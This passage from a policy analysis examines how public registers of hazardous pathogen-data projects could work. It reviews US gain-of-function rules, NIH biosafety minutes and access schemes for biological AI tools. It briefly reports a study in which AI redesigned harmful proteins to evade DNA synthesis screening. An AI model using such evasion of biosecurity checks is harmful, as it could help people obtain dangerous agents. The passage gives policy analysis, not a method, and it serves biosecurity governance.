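ASPR withholds the subject of the project referred in 2024 because nobody funded it, but it discloses the year, the refusal and that the proposal was mainly enhanced-pathogen work. The year and outcome match the proposal in Undark's article, and ASPR lists only one referral for 2024, so a reader can probably work out the subject, though not the applicant's name. ASPR's rule was sensible for its own page, but ASPR could not control what an unhappy applicant would tell a journalist.

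A gap can reveal more when the public knows the reason for it. Suppose an enclave has 50 approved projects, publishes 45 and withholds five because their titles would be hazardous. If it numbers its entries in order of approval, readers can see how many are missing and roughly when the enclave approved them. If Northfield's website lists Dr Hale as working in the enclave, but Dr Hale is in none of the 45 entries, readers can deduce that Dr Hale works on one of the five projects the enclave most wanted to hide.

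A missing entry would be a weaker signal of hazard if the enclave also withheld projects for other reasons. If it withheld 15 harmless commercial projects along with the five hazardous ones, only one in four withheld projects would be hazardous. But the register would then hide 20 projects from the public instead of five. The UK Health Data Research Alliance's exception for private entries could weaken the signal by accident, because it covers confidential agreements as well as sensitive subjects.

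Changes over time can be just as informative. A reader might notice that Dr Hale's entries named property P until last year and now refer only to "virus behaviour", or that a group that used to publish on property P every year has stopped. Such changes can have many innocent explanations, such as a retirement or a lost grant. Deleting an entry is riskier still, because anyone with an old copy of the register can see exactly what was removed. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can publicise the information and show which approaches experts find most dangerous.

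Gaps in a register would tend to help different people than full entries would. A full entry would help a novice most, who is unlikely to notice that a specialist has stopped publishing. A state with its own virologists might be watching for that. An enclave that removed its most hazardous entries might therefore protect itself from amateurs but still reveal something to a foreign intelligence service.

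Publishing nothing would avoid gaps of this kind, but it could make other governments suspicious of the enclave. Inglesby and Lipsitch note that when enhanced-pathogen research takes place in classified laboratories, other countries may worry about what those laboratories are doing. An enclave that held BDL-4 data and published nothing about its projects could cause similar worry. A careful private review by the host country's own experts would do little to reassure a rival government, which would have no reason to trust the reviewers. A public register might help somewhat, but a government that suspected a weapons programme would also suspect that the register was incomplete.

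## How have pathogen research rules divided public reporting from secrecy?

In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to create a public source of information on the most dangerous pathogen research. The policy they issued 14 months later provides only for a yearly report from a review body, with more grounds for withholding information. NIH has also told universities to post the minutes of their biosafety committees, which name the researcher and usually the virus. A laboratory project could therefore be confidential in government files but public on a university website. Neither arrangement would reveal much about an enclave, because both deal mainly with laboratory work and an enclave's researchers would work on computers.

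### What the 2025 order asked for

Executive Order 14292 deals with dangerous gain-of-function research, which the US government defines as research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could have significant consequences for society. The seven include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects and recreating an extinct one.

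Section 6 of the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* covers transparency. Officials had to write a new oversight policy requiring institutions with federal funding to report this research, including, as far as the law permitted, research they paid for with non-federal money. The reports would supply a "publicly available source of information" about the programmes and awards involved, including all future awards under the policy and, where the law allowed, awards that the government had stopped or suspended.

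This would have been close to a public register. The order doesn't specify what the "information" must include, so it might have been just a title and a university, or a full description. Either way, readers could have looked up individual awards, including the stopped ones, which a register of approved projects leaves out.

The order sets only two limits on the reporting, which must not compromise national security or the institutions' legitimate intellectual property interests. It makes no separate exception for details that might help someone repeat the work, although officials could presumably have treated those as a national security matter.

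Outsiders have little power to enforce any of this. The order's closing provisions say it creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a campaign group could not sue under the order to obtain the list. The new policy was due within 120 days, in early September 2025, but the government issued it more than ten months late.

### What the 2026 policy provides

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also creates a category of "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research for work that could lead to one of seven outcomes. Agencies may fund a project in this category only after a new review body has examined it and made a recommendation. The body must ensure that the project stays out of the banned category. It replaces the earlier system that included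 the P3CO panel.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as fulfilling its director's promise of "strong and transparent oversight", but the policy is weaker than the order on public reporting in most respects.

| Point | Order, section 6 | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Information about programmes and awards | A report on the review body's recommendations |
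| How often | Not stated | Yearly |
| Stopped or suspended awards | Included where the law permits | Not mentioned |
| Research without federal money | Included as far as the law permits | Reported to a funding agency, which treats it as proprietary "as appropriate" |
| Grounds for withholding | National security; intellectual property | The same two, plus the safety and security of research, confidential business information and sensitive information about individuals |
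| Test for withholding | Reporting must not compromise these interests | The body avoids releasing anything that "might compromise" them |

One advantage of the change from awards to recommendations is that reports should also cover the proposals the body opposed, so readers could see whether it ever advises against any. But the policy doesn't specify how much detail to include. The body could comply by announcing that it had considered 14 proposals and supported 11, without saying what any of them were about.

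The missing reference to stopped awards already matters. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. The article reports scientists' complaints that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused antibody research is not directly connected to a pathogen. Other scientists could use an official list to check these complaints project by project. Publishing the list would carry little hazard if the complaints are right, since the projects would be less dangerous than their suspension implied, but if they are wrong, it would point readers to 40 projects that the government thought too risky to continue.

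The last two rows of the table are also connected. The order would allow officials to withhold a fact if publishing it would harm national security. The policy lets the review body withhold a fact that might harm a laboratory's security, which could apply to almost anything about a dangerous pathogen, including the laboratory's name. The policy does not provide for an outside check on whether the body has used these exceptions reasonably.

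None of the exceptions mentions information hazards, although the policy's definition of "significant negative societal consequences" says that these could include an information hazard. A laboratory project could therefore fall under the policy partly because of what its results would teach people. If the review body wanted to leave the project out of its report for the same reason, it would have to rely on the exception for national security or research security. A reader who saw only the stated exception could not tell whether the body feared theft, a leak of military information or the spread of dangerous knowledge.

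### What the government keeps to itself

The policy generates much more information than the public will receive. Funding agencies must send yearly reports on the reviewed projects to the White House science office, the national security adviser and the budget office. These reports also include what institutions have disclosed about research without federal funding. The applicants' full assessments of risks and benefits go to the funding agency and the review body, but no one is required to publish them. Inglesby and Lipsitch had wanted the government to publish its own assessments before it funded such work.

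The review body must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. This looks like an improvement on P3CO, but the policy doesn't specify who receives the names or set a minimum share of outsiders. The funding agencies establish the body, and its members are "officials and subject matter experts".

GAO found that the P3CO panel saw only what agencies sent it. A private check now deals with this problem. Every applicant for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether the project might be dangerous gain-of-function research, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year, though it could audit far fewer. The auditors could find a wrongly negative answer in a file that the public would never see.

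Universities also risk more under this policy by publishing too much than by publishing too little. The policy directs them to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, the security of research or confidential business information. A university that breaks the policy may lose its federal research funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy does not require universities to tell the public about their projects, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise them not to.

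The restrictions can extend to results. A project's plan for reducing risk may include controls on sharing information, such as warning a journal before the researchers submit a paper. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* states that the policy is not meant to stop researchers from conducting or publishing their work. But Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said in an article on Huxiu that it would discourage all research related to infectious disease. Lipsitch thought its effect in practice was so uncertain that it could prove either too loose or too strict.

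The policy covers any outcome that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", and reviewers could interpret that threshold very differently. Applicants could better judge where it lies if the yearly report explained even a few decisions in general terms.

### No guidance or public list by late November

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body. It gave conflicting deadlines for guidance to universities, with 120 days (17 November) in one part and 180 days (mid-January 2027) in another. In its 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH used the shorter deadline and promised to lift the pause on suspended projects once both the guidance and the review body were in place.

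Neither the policy nor the public source of information that the order had called for seems to have been ready by late November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes that affect its researchers, still had the policy under future changes. It included no NIH guidance on the policy and listed the suspended research as paused. Harvard could have missed an announcement, but it had added an NIH notice from 16 November, so the list was fairly current. There was no sign of the public source either.

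It is too early to conclude that the government has abandoned the idea. A review body created on schedule would have been less than two months old in early December, and the policy sets no date for its first report. Section 6 of the order also still stands, so agencies could create a fuller public source through their guidance. But 19 months after the order, people outside government still could not look up the affected awards in the public source it had called for.

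### Why computational research mostly escapes

The policy does not ban purely computational research, even when researchers use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. If that research leads someone to propose making or modifying an agent, the policy applies to the proposal as usual.

Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not call for a ban on its use in hazardous biology. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments, and the policy does not require this group to publish anything.

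The invented Northfield modelling project would probably leave no public record under this system. Dr Hale would still have to state in any application for federal money whether the project was dangerous gain-of-function research, because the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. But the banned and restricted categories cover only research "with a biological agent", and a dataset is not an agent, so Dr Hale could probably answer no truthfully. The review body would then have no reason to see the project outside an audit, and the yearly report would not include it.

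An enclave's register might therefore be the only official list of such projects apart from grant databases. That would make it more valuable to the public, but also more useful to an adversary, who could not get the same information from the government's yearly report.

The policy would have more effect on where an enclave gets its data. Making the variants that BDL-4 data describe would often be dangerous gain-of-function research. Federal money would not be available for it, so new BDL-4 data would have to come mostly from privately funded or foreign laboratories. A university that received federal life sciences funding would have to report such privately funded work to an agency confidentially. A company without federal funding would not have to report it, though the policy "strongly encouraged" it to set up equivalent oversight. The most hazardous data in an enclave could therefore come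 from the projects the public knew least about.

### Biosafety committees publish names and viruses

American universities have to disclose much more about their laboratory work. Each institution that has NIH funding and works with recombinant or synthetic genetic material has an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews proposed experiments and decides what safety measures they need. The public used to have to request the committees' minutes, and U.S. Right to Know assembled its *lab accidents* collection through freedom of information requests. In March 2025, NIH told institutions in its *Implementation Update* (2025) to post approved minutes online for every meeting from 1 June. NIH also began publishing each committee's members by name and role.

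The minutes contain far more than most health registers do. According to NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*, they must include the lead researcher's name, the project title and the safety level of the laboratory. Where appropriate, they should also describe how virulent the agent is, what the researchers plan to do to it and where the genetic material comes from. Institutions must post the minutes as soon as the committee has approved them and any permitted redactions are made, and must keep them online for at least five years.

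An invented item might read "Dr R. Hale; registration 2026-041; measurement of property P in weakened, genetically modified viruses of family F; high containment; approved by nine votes to none, once the safety officer has inspected the laboratory." If Northfield posted this in June and the enclave approved Dr Hale's modelling project in September, a vague register entry would hide very little. Anyone who searched for Dr Hale's name could find the property, the virus family and the kind of data the model was likely to use.

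Minutes also record the reasons for decisions, which P3CO's critics had requested without success. NIH wants enough detail to show why a committee reached its decision, but it doesn't require the minutes to name who said what. Omitting names gives reasonable protection to the candour that Collins wanted for P3CO's reviewers, although readers might guess that a small committee's only virologist made the remarks about viruses.

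### When a university may black something out

NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) allows institutions to remove trade secrets and similar business information from their minutes, along with specific details that would "directly compromise institutional or national security" if the public saw them. They don't have to give a laboratory's exact address. They may not remove information widely available elsewhere, which normally includes the researcher's name, the grant number and the agent. NIH applies this rule even to select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly.

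NIH has in effect turned the objection that everything is already public into a rule. The rule's weakness is that it applies to each fact separately. Northfield could not withhold Dr Hale's name, which is on its website, or virus family F, which is in Dr Hale's papers. But the minutes would connect both facts to a new experiment, a safety level and a date, and that combination might not be public anywhere else. NIH's guidance doesn't address this aggregation risk. A university could argue that a combination of facts directly compromised security, but that is harder to show than that it "might compromise" security, which is the test in the July policy.

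Universities have their own rules on what to withhold. Colorado State University's *SOP on redacting IBC meeting minutes or protocols prior to release* (2018) calls for removing all locations and the names of all research staff except the lead researcher. This protects students and technicians, who are less likely than the lead researcher to be publicly associated with the work.

Virginia Tech's *Policy on Minutes Accessibility* (2011), reapproved by its committee in 2022, withholds security matters related to the possession, storage and location of select agents. It also withholds the detailed location of any biohazardous material and specific details of animal experiments. Most of these restrictions would hinder a thief, who needs to know where material is kept, more than someone looking for an idea to copy.

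Both documents predate NIH's posting rule, and Virginia Tech's might now conflict with it. If a researcher had already published papers on a select agent, NIH would expect the agent's name to stay in the minutes, while Virginia Tech might treat the name as evidence that the university possessed the agent. A university that removed only the names of select agents would also reveal which projects involved one.

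### What NIH's 2026 draft would change

On 19 August 2026, NIH proposed a new biosafety policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The current rules cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would extend them to natural bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites that cause human disease, and to toxins and prions. It would apply to all such laboratory research at any institution with NIH funding, including projects NIH didn't pay for.

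The draft's inclusion of natural viruses is probably its most important change for an enclave. Much BDL-3 data would come from measuring how existing viruses behave, which a laboratory can sometimes do without modifying them. A committee may not have to review that work today, so it may never appear in minutes. Under the draft, the laboratories that produced the enclave's data would have to describe more of their work in public, even if the enclave published nothing. The draft would not cover the modelling, because it applies only to research "in laboratory settings".

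The draft also conflicts with the spirit of the July policy on privately funded research. If a drug company paid Northfield to modify a virus, Northfield might have to report the project to its main funding agency under the July policy, and the agency could treat the report as proprietary. The draft would require Northfield's biosafety committee to name Dr Hale and describe the same experiment on the university's website, except for any trade secrets. The confidential report would contain the judgement that the project was potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which would most help someone looking for hazardous work. The division therefore makes some sense, though no official seems to have planned it.

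The proposed changes would also require institutions to post reports of laboratory incidents, including minor ones that they don't send to NIH (NIH, 2026). People can now use the Freedom of Information Act to get the reports that NIH receives. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* warns institutions that it may release these reports in full and asks them to mark confidential information so that officials can consider removing it. Automatic posting would make it much easier to see whether a laboratory had repeated accidents, but it would also show a thief which laboratories had trouble following their procedures.

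NIH's draft template for minutes (NIH, 2026) keeps almost the same grounds for removing information. The template would become compulsory, and institutions doing the research would have to post the minutes on their own websites. Those that hired an outside company to run their committee could no longer leave the minutes on the company's site. One or more members could approve some lower-risk experiments on the whole committee's behalf, which would save time, but the minutes would still have to document every approval.

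The comment period ended on 19 October, and NIH was still considering the draft in late November. The final version would take effect six months after publication.

### How the American arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What it names | Who may read it | When | Who decides on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public source under the 2025 order | Programmes and awards | Anyone | No date set; no sign of it by late November 2026 | Not stated |
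| Review body's report under the 2026 policy | Recommendations, in unspecified detail | Anyone | Yearly | The review body |
| Institutions' reports on research without federal money | Dangerous and potentially dangerous gain-of-function research | A funding agency and White House offices | Yearly | The agency decides what is proprietary |
| Biosafety committee minutes | Researcher, title, agent, safety level and reasons | Anyone | Once the committee approves them | The institution, within NIH's limits |
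| Incident reports sent to NIH, current rules | The accident or violation | Anyone who requests them | On request | NIH, under the Freedom of Information Act |

In most of these cases, the organisation that holds the information also decides what to leave out. The UK Health Data Research Alliance asked health data holders to let lay representatives review decisions to delay an entry. NIH comes closest to an outside check by listing information that institutions may not remove, so a reader can complain if a researcher's name is missing. The July policy gives readers no such list for the review body's report.

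The timing of public reports differs almost as much as their content. A committee usually approves its minutes at its next meeting, so the public might read about an experiment within weeks of the decision. The review body, however, could decide on a related proposal in January and not report it until the following year. That delay would make it harder to steal fresh data or harass a team starting its work, but it would also prevent the public from objecting before the experiment began.

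### Whether publication has caused harm

Neither NIH's guidance on minutes nor the July policy cites a case in which published information helped someone misuse research or led to harassment. NIH lets institutions remove committee members' home addresses and telephone numbers, so officials have evidently considered that someone might bother members at home. The documented use of the published information is scrutiny by campaigners such as U.S. Right to Know.

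This is weak evidence that publication is safe. Universities have had to post their minutes only since June 2025, and someone who got an idea from them would be unlikely to tell anyone. Harassment would be easier to detect because victims could report it, but they might not know how the harasser found their names. The minutes also mix routine work on harmless viruses with the occasional dangerous project, and a safety level mainly describes the precautions staff need. An enclave's register would have no such routine entries, so even a long record of minutes published without incident would not show that the register could be published safely.

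## What do controlled-access schemes for biological AI publish about their users?

Organisations that restrict access to biological AI publish a fair amount about how to apply but very little about who gets in. OpenAI has named some users of its life sciences model, but its access pages don't include a full list or a count of refusals. Microsoft's account of a scheme it set up with a biosecurity non-profit names no users. Although these schemes mostly control models, code or datasets rather than running a full enclave, they also have to decide how much to tell the public about the people they approve.

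### Rules and decisions

A scheme can publish its rules on what applicants have to show, its decisions, or both. Readers can see from the decisions how the scheme treated the people who applied.

Suppose a scheme publishes a rule that applicants must have a legitimate research purpose. It approves one university's application to model property P in virus family F but rejects a rival institute's application to do nearly the same work. Unless the scheme also publishes its decisions, nobody outside it can see that it treated the two applicants differently.

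This matters less when the rule is precise. If a scheme requires only an institutional email address, a reader can predict nearly every outcome. A requirement of "clear public benefit" could admit or exclude almost anyone, so readers need to see some decisions to know what it means in practice.

Publishing rules is also less hazardous than publishing decisions. A published decision can connect a named person to a sensitive project, as a register entry does. An impostor could use published rules to prepare a more convincing application, but the rules reveal nothing about what approved researchers are working on.

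### Proposals that concentrate on rules

Bloomfield and colleagues want rules precise enough to leave little room for local judgement. The rules might specify the pathogen family, the traits an experiment will observe and the amount of data collected. Researchers could then work out for themselves which Biosecurity Data Level applies.

Under the proposal, researchers would sign agreements limiting them to projects in the public interest and ruling out "unduly dangerous aims". To approve a project, someone would still have to judge whether its aims were unduly dangerous. The proposal doesn't mention publishing those decisions or the number of refusals.

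The environment would hold much of the information a register needs. Audit logs would record who used the data, when and how, with cryptographic signatures to prevent tampering. Bloomfield and colleagues want the logs for tracing misuse and checking compliance, and don't propose to publish them. They mention public job logs in passing, but only as a way to make analyses reproducible.

Another proposed security measure is to plant decoy data that no legitimate researcher would need, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alarm. A public job log might weaken this measure if it showed which datasets approved researchers used, because an intruder could then avoid the rest.

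The strongest part of the proposal is its review process. The Pathogen Data Board would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, and would examine some of the more worrying experiments itself. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues want this partly because scientists have complained that NIH's decisions on access to genetic data can seem arbitrary, or aimed at lines of research that officials dislike.

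However, appeals would mainly protect applicants. Southmere could challenge its refusal, but Northfield would have no reason to challenge its own approval. If that approval was reckless, someone else would have to find out about it and object.

Carter and Butchello (2026) make a similar proposal in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework sorts AI tools into four risk levels. Anyone could download a level 1 tool. A user who wanted a full copy of a level 4 tool would need a specific project, which the host might check by asking for grant documents or contacting a colleague. The checks would be lighter if users could only send requests to a model on the host's own computers.

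Carter and Butchello ask hosts for "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria". They don't propose publishing approved users, their purposes or the number of refusals, although it would be hard to show consistency without some information about a host's decisions.

Their own interviews suggest why this could matter. Common tests of legitimacy favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees therefore wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to make the judgement instead of an automated check. Flexibility might help a small, little-known laboratory, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict from the rules. The laboratory's director could read every criterion and still not know whether the host had ever approved a similar laboratory.

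The framework also draws on six case studies of organisations that manage access or are considering it, and none describes a public list of approved users. One foundation has mostly dealt with people it already knows. A US national laboratory vets its collaborators, but its funders generally decide who needs vetting. Another national laboratory has an epidemic model that only federal agencies may use, so the public knows what kind of user it has but not which agencies have asked for results.

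Carter and Butchello do not name the organisations in their case studies, but they list their contributors, with employers, in the next appendix. One case describes an international organisation that funds vaccine development, and the list includes three CEPI employees. Readers can easily guess that the organisation is CEPI, which does no harm because CEPI discusses its platform openly. If an enclave published its projects' purposes without names, readers might be able to guess the names just as easily.

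CEPI's planned AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, has no published user list either, which is less surprising because CEPI is still working out how to govern it. Carter and Olsen mention no plan to publish approved users or refusals. They write that CEPI must define "clear, objective criteria" for access in advance, but also report that participants at the Nairobi workshop wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context. CEPI could try to do both, but the more its reviewers consider context, the less applicants will learn from the criteria.

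### What working schemes disclose

In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins to evade the software that DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked confidentially on fixes before publishing, and then had to decide how to share data and code that might help someone evade screening.

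Microsoft placed the material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS therefore collects the main contents of a register entry. In its account, Microsoft doesn't name any approved users or committee members, or give the number of refusals, although IBBIS could report these separately.

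Approved users sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. Microsoft doesn't say whether users may tell others that they have access. Some will probably reveal it by publishing their results, since the scheme exists partly so that scientists can repeat and extend the study, but the public would not hear about users who published nothing.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently and planned for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. The arrangements also allow for declassification when the risks subside. Microsoft describes no plan to make the record of who had access public, although that record might also become less sensitive over time.

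OpenAI discloses more. In April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research that only approved organisations may use. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the model's preview period, details the criteria. An applicant needed a legitimate research purpose with clear public benefit, a way to report misconduct, and a named person responsible for safety. The person who submitted the form also had to pass a government ID check.

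Decisions about access matter more for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 than for an ordinary chatbot. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI also chose not to use automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time. Its "primary safeguard" is trusted access, supplemented by monitoring after approval, so a mistaken approval would remove much of the protection.

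OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, "and others", as organisations given access, but describes their purpose only as speeding up research and discovery.

OpenAI's May announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, is more specific. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which helps companies screen DNA orders, would test how well the model assesses threats. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was looking at how AI tools could help its scientists develop medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to use the model to screen altered enzymes, partly to characterise emerging biological threats. CEPI would use it for vaccine development. The announcement also quotes a named scientist at Fourth Eon and another at Lawrence Livermore.

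Much like a register entry, each of these descriptions gives an organisation, a purpose and an approximate date. They suggest that neither OpenAI nor these users thought naming an organisation was always too dangerous. But OpenAI picked the examples to publicise a biodefence programme, and these may be the easiest users to defend. The descriptions also don't show how many organisations "others" covers.

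OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* also describes two tiers of access, Discovery for everyday scientific work and Research for frontier biology. The announcements don't show which tier any named organisation has. Each approved organisation controls which of its staff can use the model, so even a complete list of organisations would not identify individual users.

OpenAI runs a separate scheme for its general-purpose models. The terms in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* allow customers to use their access only for the activities in their approved application. OpenAI therefore has a written record of each customer's purpose, but the terms don't provide for publishing it.

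Anthropic also checks some scientific users. NTI's *Risky Business* counts Anthropic's Claude Science among the trusted-access programmes companies have already deployed. According to Anthropic, a laboratory head at an academic or non-profit institution must verify their position to join its team plan for scientists, and can then add the rest of the laboratory. An enclave would approve the project as well as checking the person's job.

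A 2026 call for rare disease research comes closer to project approval. Anthropic told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers, which are automated filters for risky requests, "may be eligible for exemptions". A public list of exempt projects would carry some of the same hazard as a list of BDL-4 projects, because it would show which research resembled something dangerous. The signal would be weaker, since the filters can also flag harmless work.

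Biohub, a research organisation that offers biological AI models, has a form for scientists who need to work with restricted keywords or sequences. Reviews can take up to 30 days, according to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*. If Biohub published each applicant's purpose in full, readers might work out some of the restricted words.

The table applies the same four questions to the two proposals and to the three schemes with the fullest public accounts.

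| Scheme | Who was approved? | For what purpose? | How many were refused? | Who reviews decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDL proposal | Logged; publication not proposed | Logged; publication not proposed | Not mentioned | An independent body, on appeal |
| NTI framework | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft and IBBIS | Not in Microsoft's account | Not in Microsoft's account | Not in Microsoft's account | An unnamed committee decides; no further review mentioned |
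| CEPI's engine (in development) | No plan stated | No plan stated | No plan stated | Not settled |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Some organisations | Given for some of them | No figure on the access pages or in the June system card | OpenAI decides; no outside review mentioned |

### Who checks the reviewers

In the Microsoft and IBBIS scheme, an expert committee makes the decisions. This is probably better than leaving them to one employee, but Microsoft doesn't describe anyone who could overrule the committee.

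OpenAI reviews GPT-Rosalind applications itself. Its Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards plan for the June release, according to the OpenAI system card, but that approval did not cover individual customers. Applicants can track their own requests. OpenAI tells those who want to question a decision to follow the instructions in their decision notice or contact customer support.

Under the terms for the general-purpose models, OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund if it decides "in its sole discretion" that this is necessary for safety or for its business. The terms don't include an appeal against losing biology access.

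OpenAI also has a financial interest in approving more customers because it sells access to GPT-Rosalind, though a scandal over misuse could cost it far more than they bring in. Bloomfield and colleagues argue for a neutral arbiter because they think research bodies that oversee themselves may not be objective about the risks. They had scientific funders and universities in mind, but the argument applies at least as well to a company reviewing its own customers.

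### Why a company might keep its users private for business reasons

OpenAI doesn't explain on its access pages why it publishes no full list of users. It may consider such a list hazardous, but companies often keep their customers confidential even when no danger is involved. Suppose a drug company uses a biological model to design an arthritis drug. An entry naming the company and its purpose could alert competitors before it had filed a patent. The AI company might also worry that its own rivals would use the list to approach its customers.

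Controlled access to biological data often already serves commercial purposes. The foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies restricts access mainly to give the scientists who produced a dataset time to publish or file a provisional patent application. Carter and Olsen plan to use one access system for dangerous capabilities, company secrets, licensed data and patient records. This is efficient, but someone who saw only that a user's name was missing could not tell which of these CEPI was protecting.

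Commercial confidentiality and information hazards justify different amounts of secrecy. If publishing Brightwater's entry would harm only Brightwater, the company can weigh that harm and agree to be named, as Moderna and Amgen presumably did, but it cannot accept the risk of helping someone start a pandemic on everyone else's behalf. Commercial secrecy also tends to become unnecessary once a company has patented or announced its drug, while a hazard may last much longer and may even grow.

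Commercial secrecy also applies to far more projects than security concerns do. Brightwater would want to hide its arthritis drug as much as a project on a dangerous virus, but only the virus project would be hazardous to list. A scheme that cited "security" for withholding both would exaggerate the danger of most of its work.

Hiding the number of refusals is harder to justify on either ground. Announcing that a scheme had refused 30 of 200 applications would reveal no company's plans and no dangerous research. The scheme's operator might still prefer not to publish the figure, because a high one could discourage applicants and a low one could make the checks look lax. But the public has good reason to want to know if the checks are lax.

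A company that keeps its user list confidential for commercial reasons can still share it with the government. In June 2026, OpenAI released its general-purpose GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Quartz (2026) called the partners "government-approved", which suggests that officials had a say in choosing them. The release wasn't specific to biology, but a company could report its vetted biology users in the same way.

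Some researchers might object to that more than to a public list. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests will make them targets of intimidation or funding cuts. Keeping the list from the public would give some protection against intimidation, but not against funding cuts if the list went to the government that paid for their research.

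## What could an enclave publish in place of a full register?

An enclave that cannot safely publish a full register could leave hazardous details out of its entries, publish the entries later, publish only totals, or let a few inspectors read everything and report to the public. Removing names protects less than it seems to, because readers can often recover them from public grants. Inspection could allow the most thorough checking, but a failed attempt in 2012 to share two bird flu papers with vetted readers suggests that an enclave should arrange inspections before it approves its first project.

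NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) describes three ways to make hazardous findings safer to communicate: changing the content, the timing or the distribution. The table applies these to an invented register entry, "Northfield University; model to predict property P in virus family F; BDL-4 data; approved 3 March."

| Design | What the public would read about the project |
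|---|---|
| Graded entries | "Northfield University; computer model of virus traits; approved in March; short entry." |
| Generalised entries | "A university will train a model to help vaccine makers prepare for outbreaks. Someone could misuse the model, so it will stay inside the enclave. BDL-4 data; approved in the first quarter." |
| Delayed entries | Nothing for two years, then the full entry |
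| Counts | "Approved this year: 31. Refused: 9. Breaches: 2." |
| Sealed entries | "Entry 58; sealed on 3 March; 7c1e…94b0." |
| Inspected register | "The inspectors read all 31 of this year's approvals. They questioned three, and the enclave changed the conditions on one." |

### Full entries for some projects, short ones for others

With graded entries, the enclave would publish full entries for projects that use BDL-3 data and short ones for projects that use BDL-4 data. The public could scrutinise most projects closely and would still know which organisations had the most hazardous data.

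NSABB took a similar approach to flu research. It listed four warning signs in a study: the work makes a virus more harmful, the harm could come soon, vaccines and treatments are lacking or weak, and someone could misuse the findings with little further information or skill. If a study had only some of these signs, the researchers might need to change less before publishing. The board was advising on papers, so its approach is a precedent for grading by hazard but not for a graded register.

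Readers could infer from a short entry that the project used BDL-4 data, even if the enclave left the level out. As with missing entries, the enclave could weaken this signal by also shortening some entries for safer projects, such as a few BDL-3 entries chosen at random. It could announce that it did this without revealing which short entries were for BDL-4 projects.

### Entries without names or places

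Britain publishes descriptions of licensed animal research without revealing who does it. The law requires this for projects licensed under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (ASPA), according to the Home Office's *Non-technical summaries of projects granted under ASPA*. Each summary gives the project's aims, its likely harms and benefits, and the number and types of animals. The European rules in *Chapter IV Authorisation* require summaries to be anonymous and to omit the names and addresses of the institution and its staff.

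These summaries can be frank. In the Northern Ireland Department of Health's *Non-Technical Summary* (2026), one group of applicants expects to use about 17,400 mice over five years to study immunity to bacterial infection. They say the mice will develop pneumonia and some may become sicker than expected, so they class the infection experiments as severe. A reader can weigh the suffering against the hoped-for vaccines without knowing which laboratory would do the work.

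An enclave could ask its applicants similar questions about what might go wrong, how bad it could be and what would prevent it. The public could then judge whether the benefits seemed worth the risk, but could not see whether one laboratory received most of the approvals or whether a reviewer had approved a colleague's project.

The British system withholds the names of people and places but discloses much of the science. This would protect Dr Hale from harassment but do little about an attention hazard. An enclave would also have to describe the science vaguely, so its entries would be much less informative: "someone could misuse the model" rather than a description of mice with pneumonia.

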